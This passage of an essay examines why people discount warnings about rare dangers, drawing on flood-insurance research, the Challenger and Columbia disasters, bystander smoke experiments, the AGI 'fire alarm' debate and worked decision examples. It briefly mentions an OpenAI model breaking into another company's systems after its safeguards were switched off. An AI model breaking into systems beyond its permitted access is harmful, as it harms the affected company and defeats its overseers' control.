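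Other researchers have had trouble repeating the urn result. Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure*, reviews two later studies. One found the reverse, and the other found no clear preference when the questions were grouped as in the original. Theil then gave 118 students in Vienna the same six risks, but stated the losses as money and the probabilities as losses per thousand. 60% insured against the rarest and largest loss, and 28% against the most likely one. He concludes that the 1977 preference was an artefact of the urns and points. He may be right about the preference, but 40% of his students still declined fairly priced insurance against the largest loss.

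The best laboratory evidence for a threshold below which people ignore a risk comes from individual answers rather than averages. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. The average bid was close to the average loss at every probability except the lowest, 1%, where some people bid zero and others bid far more than the insurance was worth. This split lasted through 50 rounds when the researchers raised the loss to $40, which made the insurance worth 40 cents. If everyone had merely underestimated the risk, the bids should have clustered below 40 cents.

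*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports the same pattern with much larger sums and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for protection, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Fewer people would pay nothing when the probability was vague than when they knew it exactly. So uncertainty about the odds, which is normal with a new technology, doesn't necessarily make people ignore a danger.

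### Dutch homeowners behind the dikes

Roughly half of the Netherlands lies behind dikes, but the last severe coastal flood was in 1953, so few Dutch homeowners have seen one. In *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta*, Mol, Botzen and colleagues (2020) asked 1,848 homeowners how often a flood would reach their home. For most, the official estimate was once in 1,250 years. But 28% said never, a somewhat larger group said at least once a century, and few gave an answer in between. More people overestimated the probability than underestimated it.

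This looks like the split between zero and high bids, although the survey measured beliefs rather than bids. Someone who thinks a flood is impossible would ignore it even without a cutoff below which they dismiss risks. The wording also mattered. When the same people picked from a list of verbal categories, only about 15% chose zero. Those who remembered high water in nearby rivers gave higher probabilities, but the survey can't show whether the memory caused the worry or worried people remember more.

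An online experiment tested the threshold more directly by asking 1,041 Dutch homeowners what they would pay to insure against a €60,000 flood loss at nine different probabilities. About 6% would pay nothing at any of them, and three-quarters would already pay something at 1 in 10,000. Homeowners who worried about floods, or expected to regret being uninsured, were willing to pay at lower probabilities. If these answers are typical, a threshold as high as 1% is unusual among people who are thinking about the danger. But in everyday life, people are rarely prompted to think about floods as these homeowners were.

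### Flood insurance before and after a flood

The US government created a national flood insurance programme in 1968 and heavily subsidised the premiums. In the first four years, fewer than 3,000 of the country's 21,000 flood-prone communities joined. Rapid City, South Dakota, had 29 policies in force when a flood did $163 million of damage there in June 1972. The next year Congress made insurance a condition of many mortgages in flood zones. Even so, Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of American properties exposed to flooding are uninsured.

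Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, measured how floods affect the number of homes with flood insurance. He combined government records of flood policies with 18 years of floods that the president had declared disasters. In the year after a flood, the number of insured homes in the affected communities rose, and the increase peaked at 9%. It then shrank steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero. The same pattern followed a second flood.

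The pattern is hard to justify as learning. Most communities had decades of flood records and public maps of the danger, so residents could learn very little about the odds from one more flood. Premiums don't rise or fall because a home has flooded, so a change in price can't explain the jump in insurance purchases. People in unflooded towns that shared a television market with a flooded one also bought more insurance, though they had no damage of their own. Their increase was about a third as large as the one in flooded towns. They responded just as strongly when the flooded town had a very different flood history from theirs, which suggests that seeing a flood influenced them more than what it implied about their own risk.

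To claim causation, Gallagher assumes that, given a place's geography and the general trend over time, the year a flood arrives is a matter of chance. That is plausible, and it makes the study much stronger than a comparison of people with and without insurance. The study is weaker on why the effect fades. Residents may forget, or they may move away and sell to people who never saw the flood. Gallagher had only community totals and couldn't follow households, but insurance take-up fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers account for some of the decline.

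The 9% is also small. If people were waiting only for a visible disaster, we would expect far more of them to buy insurance after one.

### Other reasons for going without insurance

Cost does not seem to be the main reason people skip insurance. The early programme subsidised premiums, and *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* found that demand in Georgia between 1978 and 2010 responded relatively little to price. A threshold below which people treat a risk as zero could explain this, because they would see no value in a discount on protection against something they think won't happen. But so could other things, such as homeowners never hearing about the discount.

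Limited income is harder to rule out. A flood doesn't make anyone richer, so the households that bought a policy after one could probably have afforded it the year before. But those households are only the extra 9%, and those that stayed uninsured may include many that couldn't afford a policy. In the Dutch experiment, income was unrelated to how likely a flood had to be before people would pay anything, though the money was mostly hypothetical.

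Homeowners may also expect the government to rescue them. Economists call this charity hazard, a term Trout (2025) uses in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* for cases in which the prospect of a bailout limits what someone stands to lose. In 1974 Kunreuther and his colleagues interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,006 in Californian earthquake areas, about half of them insured. Slovic and colleagues report that most expected no federal aid and seemed not to have considered how they would recover. This is good evidence that few were counting on a rescue, though what people tell an interviewer may differ from what they assume. Some later studies reviewed in *Natural hazard insurance demand* found that government relief displaces flood insurance, while another reached a contrary result.

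The same interviews support plain ignorance as an explanation. *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) reports that many homeowners knew nothing about the available insurance or were wrong about its terms, and had little idea how likely a disaster was. Ignorance can't explain the laboratory results, because participants were given the odds and some still paid nothing. Outside the laboratory, the two explanations are hard to separate, because the threshold could produce the ignorance. A person who has dismissed floods has no reason to read about flood insurance. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) suggests that this can even be rational, because finding out the probability of a rare event takes time and effort that may not seem worthwhile to someone who expects it to be tiny.

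Based on these studies, cost and expected aid are unlikely to fully explain the early American figures. Income could still be an explanation for poorer households. The studies also don't show how many people ignored a risk they understood and how many had never looked into it.

### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

Governments prepare for disasters on behalf of people who may never think about disasters, but governments also need votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether American voters reward preparation. They compared county results in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county. The president's party did better where relief spending had been higher, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on its vote.

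Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in future damage. Yet over the period they studied, the government spent roughly fifteen times as much on relief as on preparedness, as one would expect if politicians had noticed that relief wins more votes.

Healy and Malhotra took account of differences between counties, such as disaster damage and previous votes. But nobody assigned the money at random, and a president may send relief to places where his party is already gaining. County totals also don't show why people voted as they did. Voters may want to see a disaster before they credit a politician with fighting it. Equally, they may never have heard of the preparedness grants, since it is obvious who sent a relief cheque but not who paid for a stronger culvert. And because much of the $15 arrives after the next election, even a well-informed voter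 might struggle to say which president was responsible for it.

### From SARS to COVID-19

The 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that killed nearly 800 people, is another test of whether seeing a disaster makes people react sooner to the next one. It hit a few places hard, including Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and Toronto, and largely spared the rest of the world. When a related virus appeared in Wuhan in 2019, Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from the city on 31 December, before most governments had said anything about it.

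In *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Hong Ru, Endong Yang and Kunru Zou found that people in countries with past SARS cases paid attention to the new virus earlier, judging by their internet searches, and that governments there acted sooner.

This fits the idea that people act on what they have seen, but the comparison can't prove it. Many of the places with SARS experience are in East Asia. Their close travel links with China gave them more reason to worry in January 2020, whatever they remembered of SARS, and people in several of them were already more used to wearing masks. Researchers can adjust for some of these differences, but the countries that had SARS are too few and too similar to isolate the effect of that experience.

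Canada does not fit the theory well. SARS killed 44 people there, and the official inquiry in Ontario concluded that "reasonable steps to reduce risk should not await scientific certainty". Yet the country's public health agency still rated the danger from COVID-19 as low until mid-March 2020.

Taiwan's memory also lasted far longer than that of American flood victims, whose extra insurance had disappeared within about nine years. One plausible reason is that Taiwan set up a permanent command centre for epidemics in 2004, which could follow its plans whether or not its staff had lived through SARS. If so, part of the apparent effect of having seen a disaster comes from the laws and institutions that people created just afterwards, while they still cared.

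### Safe or lucky

A near miss is an event that could have been a disaster but was not, partly by luck. Unlike a false alarm, it involves real danger. But the person who escaped may not see the difference, since in both cases nothing happened to her.

In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin asked participants to imagine owning a house in an at-risk area and decide whether to buy flood insurance. Some read that the house had escaped damage in earlier storms by luck, and they were less likely to buy the insurance than participants who read nothing about earlier storms. This was true even of participants with a particular interest in natural disasters. In a second experiment, near misses also made people less willing to evacuate, even though the researchers told them the probability of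 damage.

The three researchers then varied how they described the near miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), some participants read that past storms had done their house no harm. Others read the same thing, along with a sign of how badly things might have gone, such as a tree falling on a neighbour's car. The first group took more risks than people with no history of storms. The reminder cancelled this effect and encouraged people to protect themselves. The researchers found similar results with cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

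The same event can make a sensible person more or less worried, depending on which details she notes. Suppose a homeowner thinks it equally likely that her street is flood-prone or safe. On a flood-prone street, a big storm has a 20% chance of flooding her house and a 30% chance of bringing water to the doorstep and no further. On a safe street, the chances are 1% and 4%. A storm comes and the water stops at her doorstep. If she notes only that the house stayed dry, which had an 80% chance of happening on a flood-prone street and a 99% chance on a safe one, her belief that the street is flood-prone should fall from 50% to 45%. If she notes where the water stopped, which had a 30% chance on a flood-prone street and a 4% chance on a safe one, her belief should rise from 50% to 88%.

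The second calculation is better because it uses everything she saw. But not every escape should alarm us. If the water stopped because a new flood wall held with plenty to spare, she has learned that the wall works.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin decided at random who read which story, so the stories must have caused the difference in choices. The flood insurance records and the SARS comparison can't establish cause as firmly. But the storms and houses in the experiments were imaginary, and reading about a neighbour's car may affect people more or less than seeing it would. The experiments also don't show how often people in real life notice that they were lucky.

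### Challenger and Columbia

Dillon and Tinsley had earlier run a version of the experiment about a space mission, reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Students and NASA staff judged the manager of an unmanned spacecraft, who made the same decisions in every version of the story. They rated him about as highly when luck saved the mission as when the mission went smoothly, and much lower when it failed.

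NASA had already lost a crew in circumstances much like these. Rubber rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but engineers found some after the second flight, in 1981. By late January 1986, they had found damage on seven of 24 flights. The joint had held each time, and NASA continued to fly.

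Managers and engineers drew opposite conclusions from the same damage to the rings. Gas had once eroded a ring by a third of its radius, and NASA treated the remaining two-thirds as a safety margin. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so a ring that had eroded had no safety margin. The January 1985 flight launched in unusual cold and came back with some of the worst damage. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, thought the crew had been lucky. That summer he warned his superiors in writing that the seals could cause loss of life.

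Surviving damage to the rings seven times was also weak evidence of safety. If the damage had a 10% chance of destroying a shuttle each time, the chance of surviving it seven times was 48%, the same as the chance of getting seven zeros in a row from the risky button in the Haifa experiment.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with near-freezing weather forecast, Boisjoly and his colleagues recommended against launching Challenger. They showed NASA a list of only the flights with damaged rings. Some of these had launched on warm days, so the link with temperature looked doubtful. Among all flights, rings were damaged on all four launches below 66°F but on only three of the 20 others. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and the company's managers withdrew it. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off the next day, killing all seven people on board.

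NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the joint, and the new seals worked. But the disaster had given visible proof only of the danger from the seals, and the shuttle had another recurring fault. Pieces of insulating foam kept breaking off the large external fuel tank during launch, sometimes hitting the shuttle. The original specifications had forbidden this as well. The board that later investigated the loss of Columbia found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which it had pictures. If each of those 65 or so flights had carried a 1% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 52% chance that all of them would return safely. In October 2002 a large piece struck a booster, and managers let the next flights go ahead while engineers looked into it.

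These cases were chosen because they ended badly. The shuttle flew with many other known faults that never hurt anyone, and an investigator who knows which fault was fatal will easily find the warnings about it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the Challenger records, concluded that the managers had broken no rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives. They had accepted a little more damage each time, for reasons that seemed sound at the time, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. So these cases can't prove that near misses make organisations careless, but they show in detail how it could happen.

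In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the shuttle Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers refused because nobody had shown that the damage was serious enough to need them, but the engineers could hardly show that without the photographs. Sixteen days after launch, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

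## How the two tendencies reinforce and oppose each other

Columbia's managers wanted proof of the damage, but they never suspected their engineers of inventing it. Someone who hears a warning about a new technology may not have seen the danger and may also suspect that the person describing it wants money or attention.

The fear of being duped and the demand for visible proof can make each other worse. People learn most of what they know about unfamiliar dangers from others, so someone who distrusts what she is told has to rely on what she can see for herself. While a danger is still growing, she can see little beyond laboratory tests, small accidents and incidents that happened under odd conditions, and her distrust gives her a reason to dismiss those too. When an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems, for example, sceptics pointed out that engineers had switched off its usual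 safeguards. They were right, but people can say something similar about most early incidents.

### From 7% to 9%

The listener in the earlier example initially thought the danger was 5% likely. A warning from an interested source raised her estimate to about 7%, and the same warning from a disinterested source would have raised it to about 32%. Suppose she acts only if her estimate is above 20%. Her threshold might be that high because the safeguard costs 60 instead of 10, or because she dreads being fooled (in the earlier formula, D would have to be 62.5).

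She now watches a demonstration of what the technology can do. Such a demonstration is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is 3. She multiplies this ratio by her odds, which are the probability that the danger is real divided by the probability that it isn't. Her odds after the warning from an interested party were 0.079, and 0.079 × 3 = 0.237, which is a probability of about 19%. If she suspects that the company staged the demonstration, the likelihood ratio might be only 1.2, which would give a probability of about 9%.

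| Source of the first warning | After the warning | After a demonstration she trusts | After one she suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 32% | 59% | 36% |
| Interested | 7% | 19% | 9% |

If the first warning had come from a disinterested source, she would have acted on it without waiting for a demonstration. The demonstration can change her decision only if she distrusted the warning, and in that case she is also more likely to distrust the demonstration.

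She doesn't have to be certain that the company cheats to arrive at a ratio of 1.2. Suppose the company could honestly produce such a demonstration 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not, which gives the ratio of 3. If she thinks there is a 64% chance that it would fake one whenever it had nothing real to show, she should expect to see an impressive demonstration 86% of the time if the danger is real and 71% of the time if it isn't, which lowers the ratio to 1.2. Even a 10% chance of fakery would lower it to about 2.3.

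The demonstration should also make her trust the company less. She considers the danger unlikely, so an honest company would probably have had nothing to show her, while a dishonest one would always have something. By Bayes' rule, her belief that this company fakes demonstrations should rise from 64% to about 89%. A second demonstration from the same company would then leave her no more worried than the first did, whereas two demonstrations she trusted would have raised her estimate of the danger to about 42%.

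Her reasoning is sound, and it protects her if the company does fake its demonstrations. But she would reason the same way about an honest company, so she can't learn from what it chooses to show her that she has misjudged it. The 19% falls just short of her threshold only because of the numbers chosen here, and a demonstration with a ratio of 4 would have taken her to 24%.

### A robot cut open on stage

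The two tendencies conflict when proof is vivid but easy to fake. Someone who relies on visible proof will accept it, while someone who fears being duped will look for a trick.

In November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented a humanoid robot called Iron in Guangzhou. It walked so smoothly that many people thought it was a woman in a suit. According to New Mobility News' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025), the company held a second demonstration within 24 hours, where an engineer cut open the robot's leg to show the machinery inside. Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* reports that some sceptics still weren't convinced and claimed the suit contained a person with a prosthetic leg.

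The first suspicion, that there was a person inside the robot, was reasonable. PC Gamer's *Xpeng CEO demonstrates the company's latest sashaying robot* remarks that this wouldn't have been the first time. Tesla had introduced its robot in 2021 with a dancer in a costume, though it didn't pretend otherwise. The better Iron walked, the more reason people had to suspect a human. The theory that the performer had a prosthetic leg is much less plausible, because XPeng would have had to find someone with the right amputation and fit machinery that looked convincing when cut open, just to win an argument on social media.

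Others have dismissed genuine footage of Chinese humanoid robots as AI-generated video. Their mistake is also understandable, because some robot footage really is computer-generated, and Chinese laboratories often film in empty offices with very smooth camera movements, which can look artificial. But these viewers deny that AI can control a robot so well by assuming that it can generate convincing video, which is also an impressive ability. As AI-generated video improves, the mistake will become more understandable, and video will become weaker evidence of anything.

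Even when seeing something persuades people, they may not be able to persuade anyone else. In December 2024 Will Duffy, an American pastor, took several well-known flat-Earthers to Antarctica to watch the sun stay up all night, which most flat-Earth theories can't explain. The travellers all admitted that the sun stayed up, and at least one gave up the theory. Many believers at home decided that the footage was a hoax and that the travellers had been plants all along. Flat-Earthers are an extreme case, but anyone who goes to check a claim in person can become another source for doubters to distrust.

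The opposite error is to trust a demonstration that is genuine but unrepresentative. Imagine a robot that manages to load a dishwasher in 5% of its attempts. If its makers film 50 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%.

A robot's developers can film many attempts and publish only a successful one, without faking a frame. A robot that always succeeded would produce the same clip, so the clip is hardly any evidence of reliability. A viewer who worries about being fooled would ask how many attempts they made, and her suspicion would be useful here.

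People may also learn little about what they want to know from a reliable demonstration. Some people once expected that a computer would need much of human general intelligence to become world chess champion. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov using methods that were of little use for anything else.

### Denying what AI can do

Doubts about robot videos are part of a wider denial of AI's abilities. Some people insist that chatbots are only sophisticated search engines, or "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender and her colleagues coined in 2021 for programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. Philosophers can reasonably ask whether chatbots understand anything, but many people use the phrase to mean that chatbots can't do anything difficult, which is false.

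Fear of being duped is one plausible cause. AI companies do exaggerate, some of their investors also promoted cryptocurrencies, and anyone who says that AI works well can sound like they are selling it. Dislike probably matters too, because people who think a technology is bad for the world are often reluctant to admit that it is good at anything.

What people see for themselves can also mislead them. Programmers know how hard it used to be to make a computer understand an ordinary sentence, so modern chatbots astonished them. Most other people had used search engines and voice assistants designed to hide that difficulty, so a chatbot can look to them like a slightly better version of those. Someone may also try a free chatbot once, get a silly answer and judge AI by it for a year, even though the best systems have improved greatly since. Some of AI's biggest achievements, such as predicting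 the shapes of proteins, mean little to people without the background to appreciate them, who would find it harder to dismiss a robot that could run a café.

Warnings about AI sound ridiculous to people who deny its abilities. A person who thinks AI can't sort her email will not worry that it might escape human control, and she may think less of anyone who does. But such people may still support strict rules on AI because they object to its use of electricity or its effect on jobs. People can also doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe without denying its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, accept that AI is an important technology but dispute how quickly it will change the world.

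It is hard to say how common outright denial is. Much of the evidence comes from online arguments, which attract people with strong opinions.

### Smoke in the waiting room

So far the listener has been judging the evidence alone, but usually she can also see how other people are reacting to it. In Latané and Darley's smoke experiment, 75% of the students who were alone reacted, compared with 10% of those sitting with two unconcerned actors. The researchers also put students together in groups of three, all of them real participants, and in only three of the eight groups did anyone report the smoke. If each student had been as likely to act as one sitting alone, the chance that somebody in a group would do so was

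1 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 98%.

In Latané and Darley's account, which Grace quotes, the students who stayed all said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire, not that they had been too embarrassed to leave. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Nearly all claimed to have paid little or no attention to the others in the room.

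A common explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others think because everyone is hiding the same doubts. Each student feels uneasy but tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting. Because they all do this, each sees a room full of calm people and concludes that nothing is wrong.

Other people's calm is good evidence of safety only if they have judged the danger for themselves. Suppose a student with two companions thinks there is a 30% chance of fire. If each companion is making up his own mind, he might stay calm 30% of the time when there is a fire and 90% of the time when there isn't. Seeing both stay calm should then lower her estimate to about 5%. But they would look the same to her if they were calm only because they were waiting for somebody else to react, and in that case their calm is no evidence and her estimate should stay at 30%.

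Embarrassment can't fully explain why bystanders hesitate. In another of Darley and Latané's experiments, students sat in separate rooms and heard over an intercom what seemed to be someone having an epileptic seizure. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, report that the students were slower to get help when they thought more people were listening, even though nobody could see them. A likely reason is that each student felt less responsible when someone else might already have gone for help.

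Later studies broadly support the original findings. A 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida, which Barleben and O'Mahony also describe, found that people alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% helped when alone and less than 53% in groups. Who else is present also matters. In one study, women who watched footage of a man attacking a woman said they would be more likely to intervene among other women and less likely among men.

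In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (Kinateder and Warren, 2016), 150 people at Brown University did a picture-matching task until a fire alarm went off. Half were in a real room and half in a virtual copy of it. Of the 50 who were alone, 26 left. Only 9 of 50 left when a second person ignored the alarm, but 38 of 50 left when that person walked out. One companion could therefore encourage caution as well as suppress it. How much danger participants said they had felt did not help predict who left, so company may change what people do more than what they believe. But participants reported this feeling only afterwards, and most people in the virtual room knew that the alarm was part of the experiment.

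The podcast Skeptoid, however, quotes a study of video footage of real public fights in several countries, which found that bystanders usually intervene and that somebody is more likely to help when more people are present. The second finding can hold even if each person is less likely to act in a crowd. If each of ten bystanders has only a 20% chance of stepping in, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. It also matters that a fight is unmistakable, while the smoke might have been steam. Most warnings about new technologies are similarly ambiguous.

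Both tendencies can be at work in such a room. A person who wants visible proof can see that nobody is leaving, which looks like proof of safety. If she also fears being duped, she has another reason not to leave first, at least when she suspects someone raised the alarm for their own benefit.

### The fire alarm debate

Yudkowsky argues that there will be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with general human-level abilities. His argument depends on what he calls common knowledge. When a fire alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody has to worry about looking foolish by leaving.

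He suggests a test for whether such worries are holding people back. People can imagine that everyone on Earth, themselves included, believes there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years and agrees on what to do about it. If acting would feel much easier in that world, uncertainty about the date is not what makes them hesitate.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect no agreed sign that AGI is near. The engineers who build the most advanced systems will always find the work hard, because companies pay them to do what is barely possible, so they will keep feeling that AGI is far away. Once a machine passes a test, people can decide that the test was easier than they had thought, as they did with chess. He also doubts that confident predictions of distant dates have much basis. He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure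 AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

He also cites a survey of 352 researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017. Some researchers were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they collectively gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Others were asked when every occupation could be automated, which is nearly the same question, and they put the 50% point 121 years away. The large gap between their answers suggests that the researchers had no settled estimate to report.

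Events since 2017 support the claim that people won't agree on a sign that AGI is near. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of an achievement that could have been an alarm, if people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, and AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from two Chinese companies had scored full marks. There was still no general agreement that AGI was imminent, although some people regard the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as a partial alarm.

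In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace replies that fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky describes. She mentions a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people sitting with calm actors stayed even though an alarm was also ringing. The psychologist who ran it told her that the participants were real but that he never wrote it up. Kinateder and Warren's figures are better evidence for her point. Only about half of the people who were alone left when the alarm rang, and fewer than a fifth left when they were with someone who ignored it.

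Grace thinks that when alarms do get people out, they do so for several reasons. They wake people who are asleep, and the noise is unbearable. In a school or a student residence, someone in authority will be angry with anyone who stays. An alarm also gives a nervous person a reason she can offer for leaving besides her own nerves. In Grace's view, most of these effects can come in small amounts and don't need one decisive moment.

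She argues that concern about other dangers grew without such a moment. A few scientists worried about early genetic engineering, and their concern spread, despite opposition, until researchers met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions. Smaller groups had already begun to worry about the ozone layer and investigate it before an influential American report appeared in 1976. She compares this to how people normally respond to a strange smell. Someone asks whether anyone else has noticed it, another person agrees that it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look.

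Grace also questions whether the groups in the experiments made a mistake. There was no fire, so the people who stayed put were right, and people on their own may be too jumpy. She doubts that hiding fear is the main motive, because many harmless actions, such as wearing a cape or being the first to dance, feel just as awkward in company, and because people often express fears loudly when their own political side shares them.

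Yudkowsky seems to be right that no single sign will settle the matter, but he also expected the debate to stay much the same until very near the end. Recent history fits Grace's picture of gradual escalation better, since public resignations, surveys of researchers and an international scientific report have all made it easier to voice concern. Gradual escalation can still be too slow, and Grace writes in a footnote that she suspects people will act together on AI too late.

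Grace's account also depends on people who speak up first and make it less embarrassing for others to follow. This should work well when the first person to speak up has nothing to gain. But many of the first to speak up about AI worked for the companies that build it. Listeners who think those people are selling something may find it more embarrassing to join them, because agreeing would look like falling for a sales pitch. Neither Grace nor Yudkowsky considers this problem, and the smoke experiments can't test it because nobody in them had anything to gain from the smoke.

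### An experiment on both tendencies

No published study appears to have measured fear of being duped and the demand for visible proof in the same people. The idea that they reinforce each other is therefore an inference from separate experiments, with some support from arithmetic and cases like XPeng's robot.

A laboratory game could test this. In each round, participants would decide whether to buy insurance against a danger that was real in only some rounds. An adviser would first give them evidence. In half of the rounds the adviser would earn a bonus if they bought the insurance, and in the other half the adviser would earn a fixed fee. Participants would watch a demonstration of the danger in some rounds and only read a summary of one in others. The researchers would select the rounds from recordings of earlier advisers so that the evidence was always exactly three times as likely when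 the danger was real as when it was not, and they would tell participants this.

Someone who cared only about the odds would buy equally often in every condition. If a participant bought less often when the adviser earned a bonus, the difference would measure her fear of being duped. If she bought more often after watching than after reading, that difference would measure her demand for visible proof. Every participant would have both scores, so the researchers could see whether the same people tended to score high on both.

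To test whether the tendencies also make each other worse, the researchers would vary who ran the demonstration. If the account above is right, giving the adviser a bonus should make people rely more on the demonstration when the experimenter runs it and less when the adviser does. If the bonus reduced purchases by the same amount regardless of what people saw and who showed it to them, the effects of the two tendencies would simply add up, and removing one tendency would not weaken the other.

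## When waiting for evidence is reasonable

In most of the experiments described so far, people had to decide using only the evidence they were given. Outside the laboratory, people can often delay a decision to learn more, so someone who asks for proof before paying for protection may be acting sensibly. Whether she is depends on how much she will learn by waiting and what she might lose in the meantime.

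### The condition for waiting

In the worked example, preparation costs C = 10 and has a probability r = 0.3 of averting a loss of L = 1,000. The danger is real with probability p = 5%. Suppose that waiting would reveal for certain whether the danger is real, but that the chance to prepare disappears first with probability h.

Preparing at once is worth p × r × L − C = 5, as before. If she waits, she prepares only if the danger turns out to be real and there is still time, which has a probability of p × (1 − h). In that case she gains r × L − C = 290. Waiting is therefore better when

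p × (1 − h) × (r × L − C) > p × r × L − C,

which is the same as

C × [1 − p × (1 − h)] > p × h × r × L.

The left side is what she can expect to save by waiting, which is the cost of preparation multiplied by the chance that she never pays it. The right side is the protection she can expect to lose by waiting, given the chance that the danger is real and she runs out of time.

At h = 0.2 the left side is 9.6 and the right side is 3, so she should wait. At h = 0.8 they are 9.9 and 12, so she should prepare now. The better choice switches from waiting to preparing at about h = 0.66.

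When h = 0.2, preparing now is worth 5, but waiting is worth 11.6. A listener can therefore accept every number in a warning, agree that preparation is worth the money, and still be right to wait.

The more likely she thinks the danger is, the less risk of delay she should accept:

| Probability that the danger is real | She should prepare now if h is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | No value of h is high enough |
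| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 50% | 3% |

All of this makes waiting look better than it usually is, because a delay rarely reveals the truth for certain. Suppose she has only a probability k of learning anything during the delay, and otherwise prepares when it ends. Waiting then makes sense only if k is above about 13% when h = 0.2, or above 53% when h = 0.5. The need for more evidence is a good reason to wait only if there is a decent chance that useful evidence will arrive in time.

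### Choices that nobody can undo

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that a planner could develop now or later, but could not restore once developed. If she expects to learn more about what the area is worth, she should be more reluctant to develop it than the average costs and benefits suggest, even if she doesn't mind risk. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." In the example above with h = 0.2, the option value of waiting is 11.6 − 5 = 6.6.

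People use this argument on both sides of disputes about precaution. Because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, there is reason to cut emissions before the science is complete. But a company that scraps a working power station can't get its money back, which is a reason to wait. Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich reviewed the theory in *Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2003) and found that the prospect of learning more doesn't always justify stronger early action. Whether it does depends on what people can reverse and how they feel about risk.

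In the worked example, nobody can recover the 10 spent on preparing. Suppose instead that the preparation is a stockpile she could sell for 8 if the danger turned out not to be real. Preparing now would then be worth 12.6 instead of 5, and waiting would be better only if h were below about 13%.

Some preparations keep doing harm on top of their initial cost. If the measure is a law that nobody manages to repeal, and it causes society a further loss of 10 when the danger isn't real, preparing now is worth −4.5. She should then wait, whatever the value of h. So a person could consistently support an emergency reserve today and oppose a permanent ban, with the same estimate of the danger in both cases.

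### Four doublings

Waiting is riskier when a danger grows quickly. Lead time is how long a protective measure takes to put in place once someone has decided on it. Suppose a capability doubles every 6 months and the lead time is 24 months. The capability will double four times while people are getting the measure ready, so it will be 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as great by the end. They have to start when it is at one-sixteenth of the dangerous level. In general, the level at which they must start, as a share of the dangerous one, is

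2^(−lead time ÷ doubling time).

If people wait for convincing proof and it first appears at a quarter of the dangerous level, they have 12 months left before the danger arrives, and a measure that takes two years to put in place will be a year late.

Most people find this sort of growth very hard to imagine. For *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series of numbers. In one, a pollution index rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. If it kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 22,000 five years later. In tasks like this one, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

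Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast surveyed Americans in late March 2020, when COVID-19 cases were multiplying, and found that many made this mistake, thinking of the growth as roughly linear. Participants supported social distancing more strongly when the researchers helped them see the real growth. Because this was an experiment, the correction probably caused the stronger support, but the researchers didn't measure whether people stayed at home. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people understood an epidemic better when they read how long cases took to double rather than the daily growth rate.

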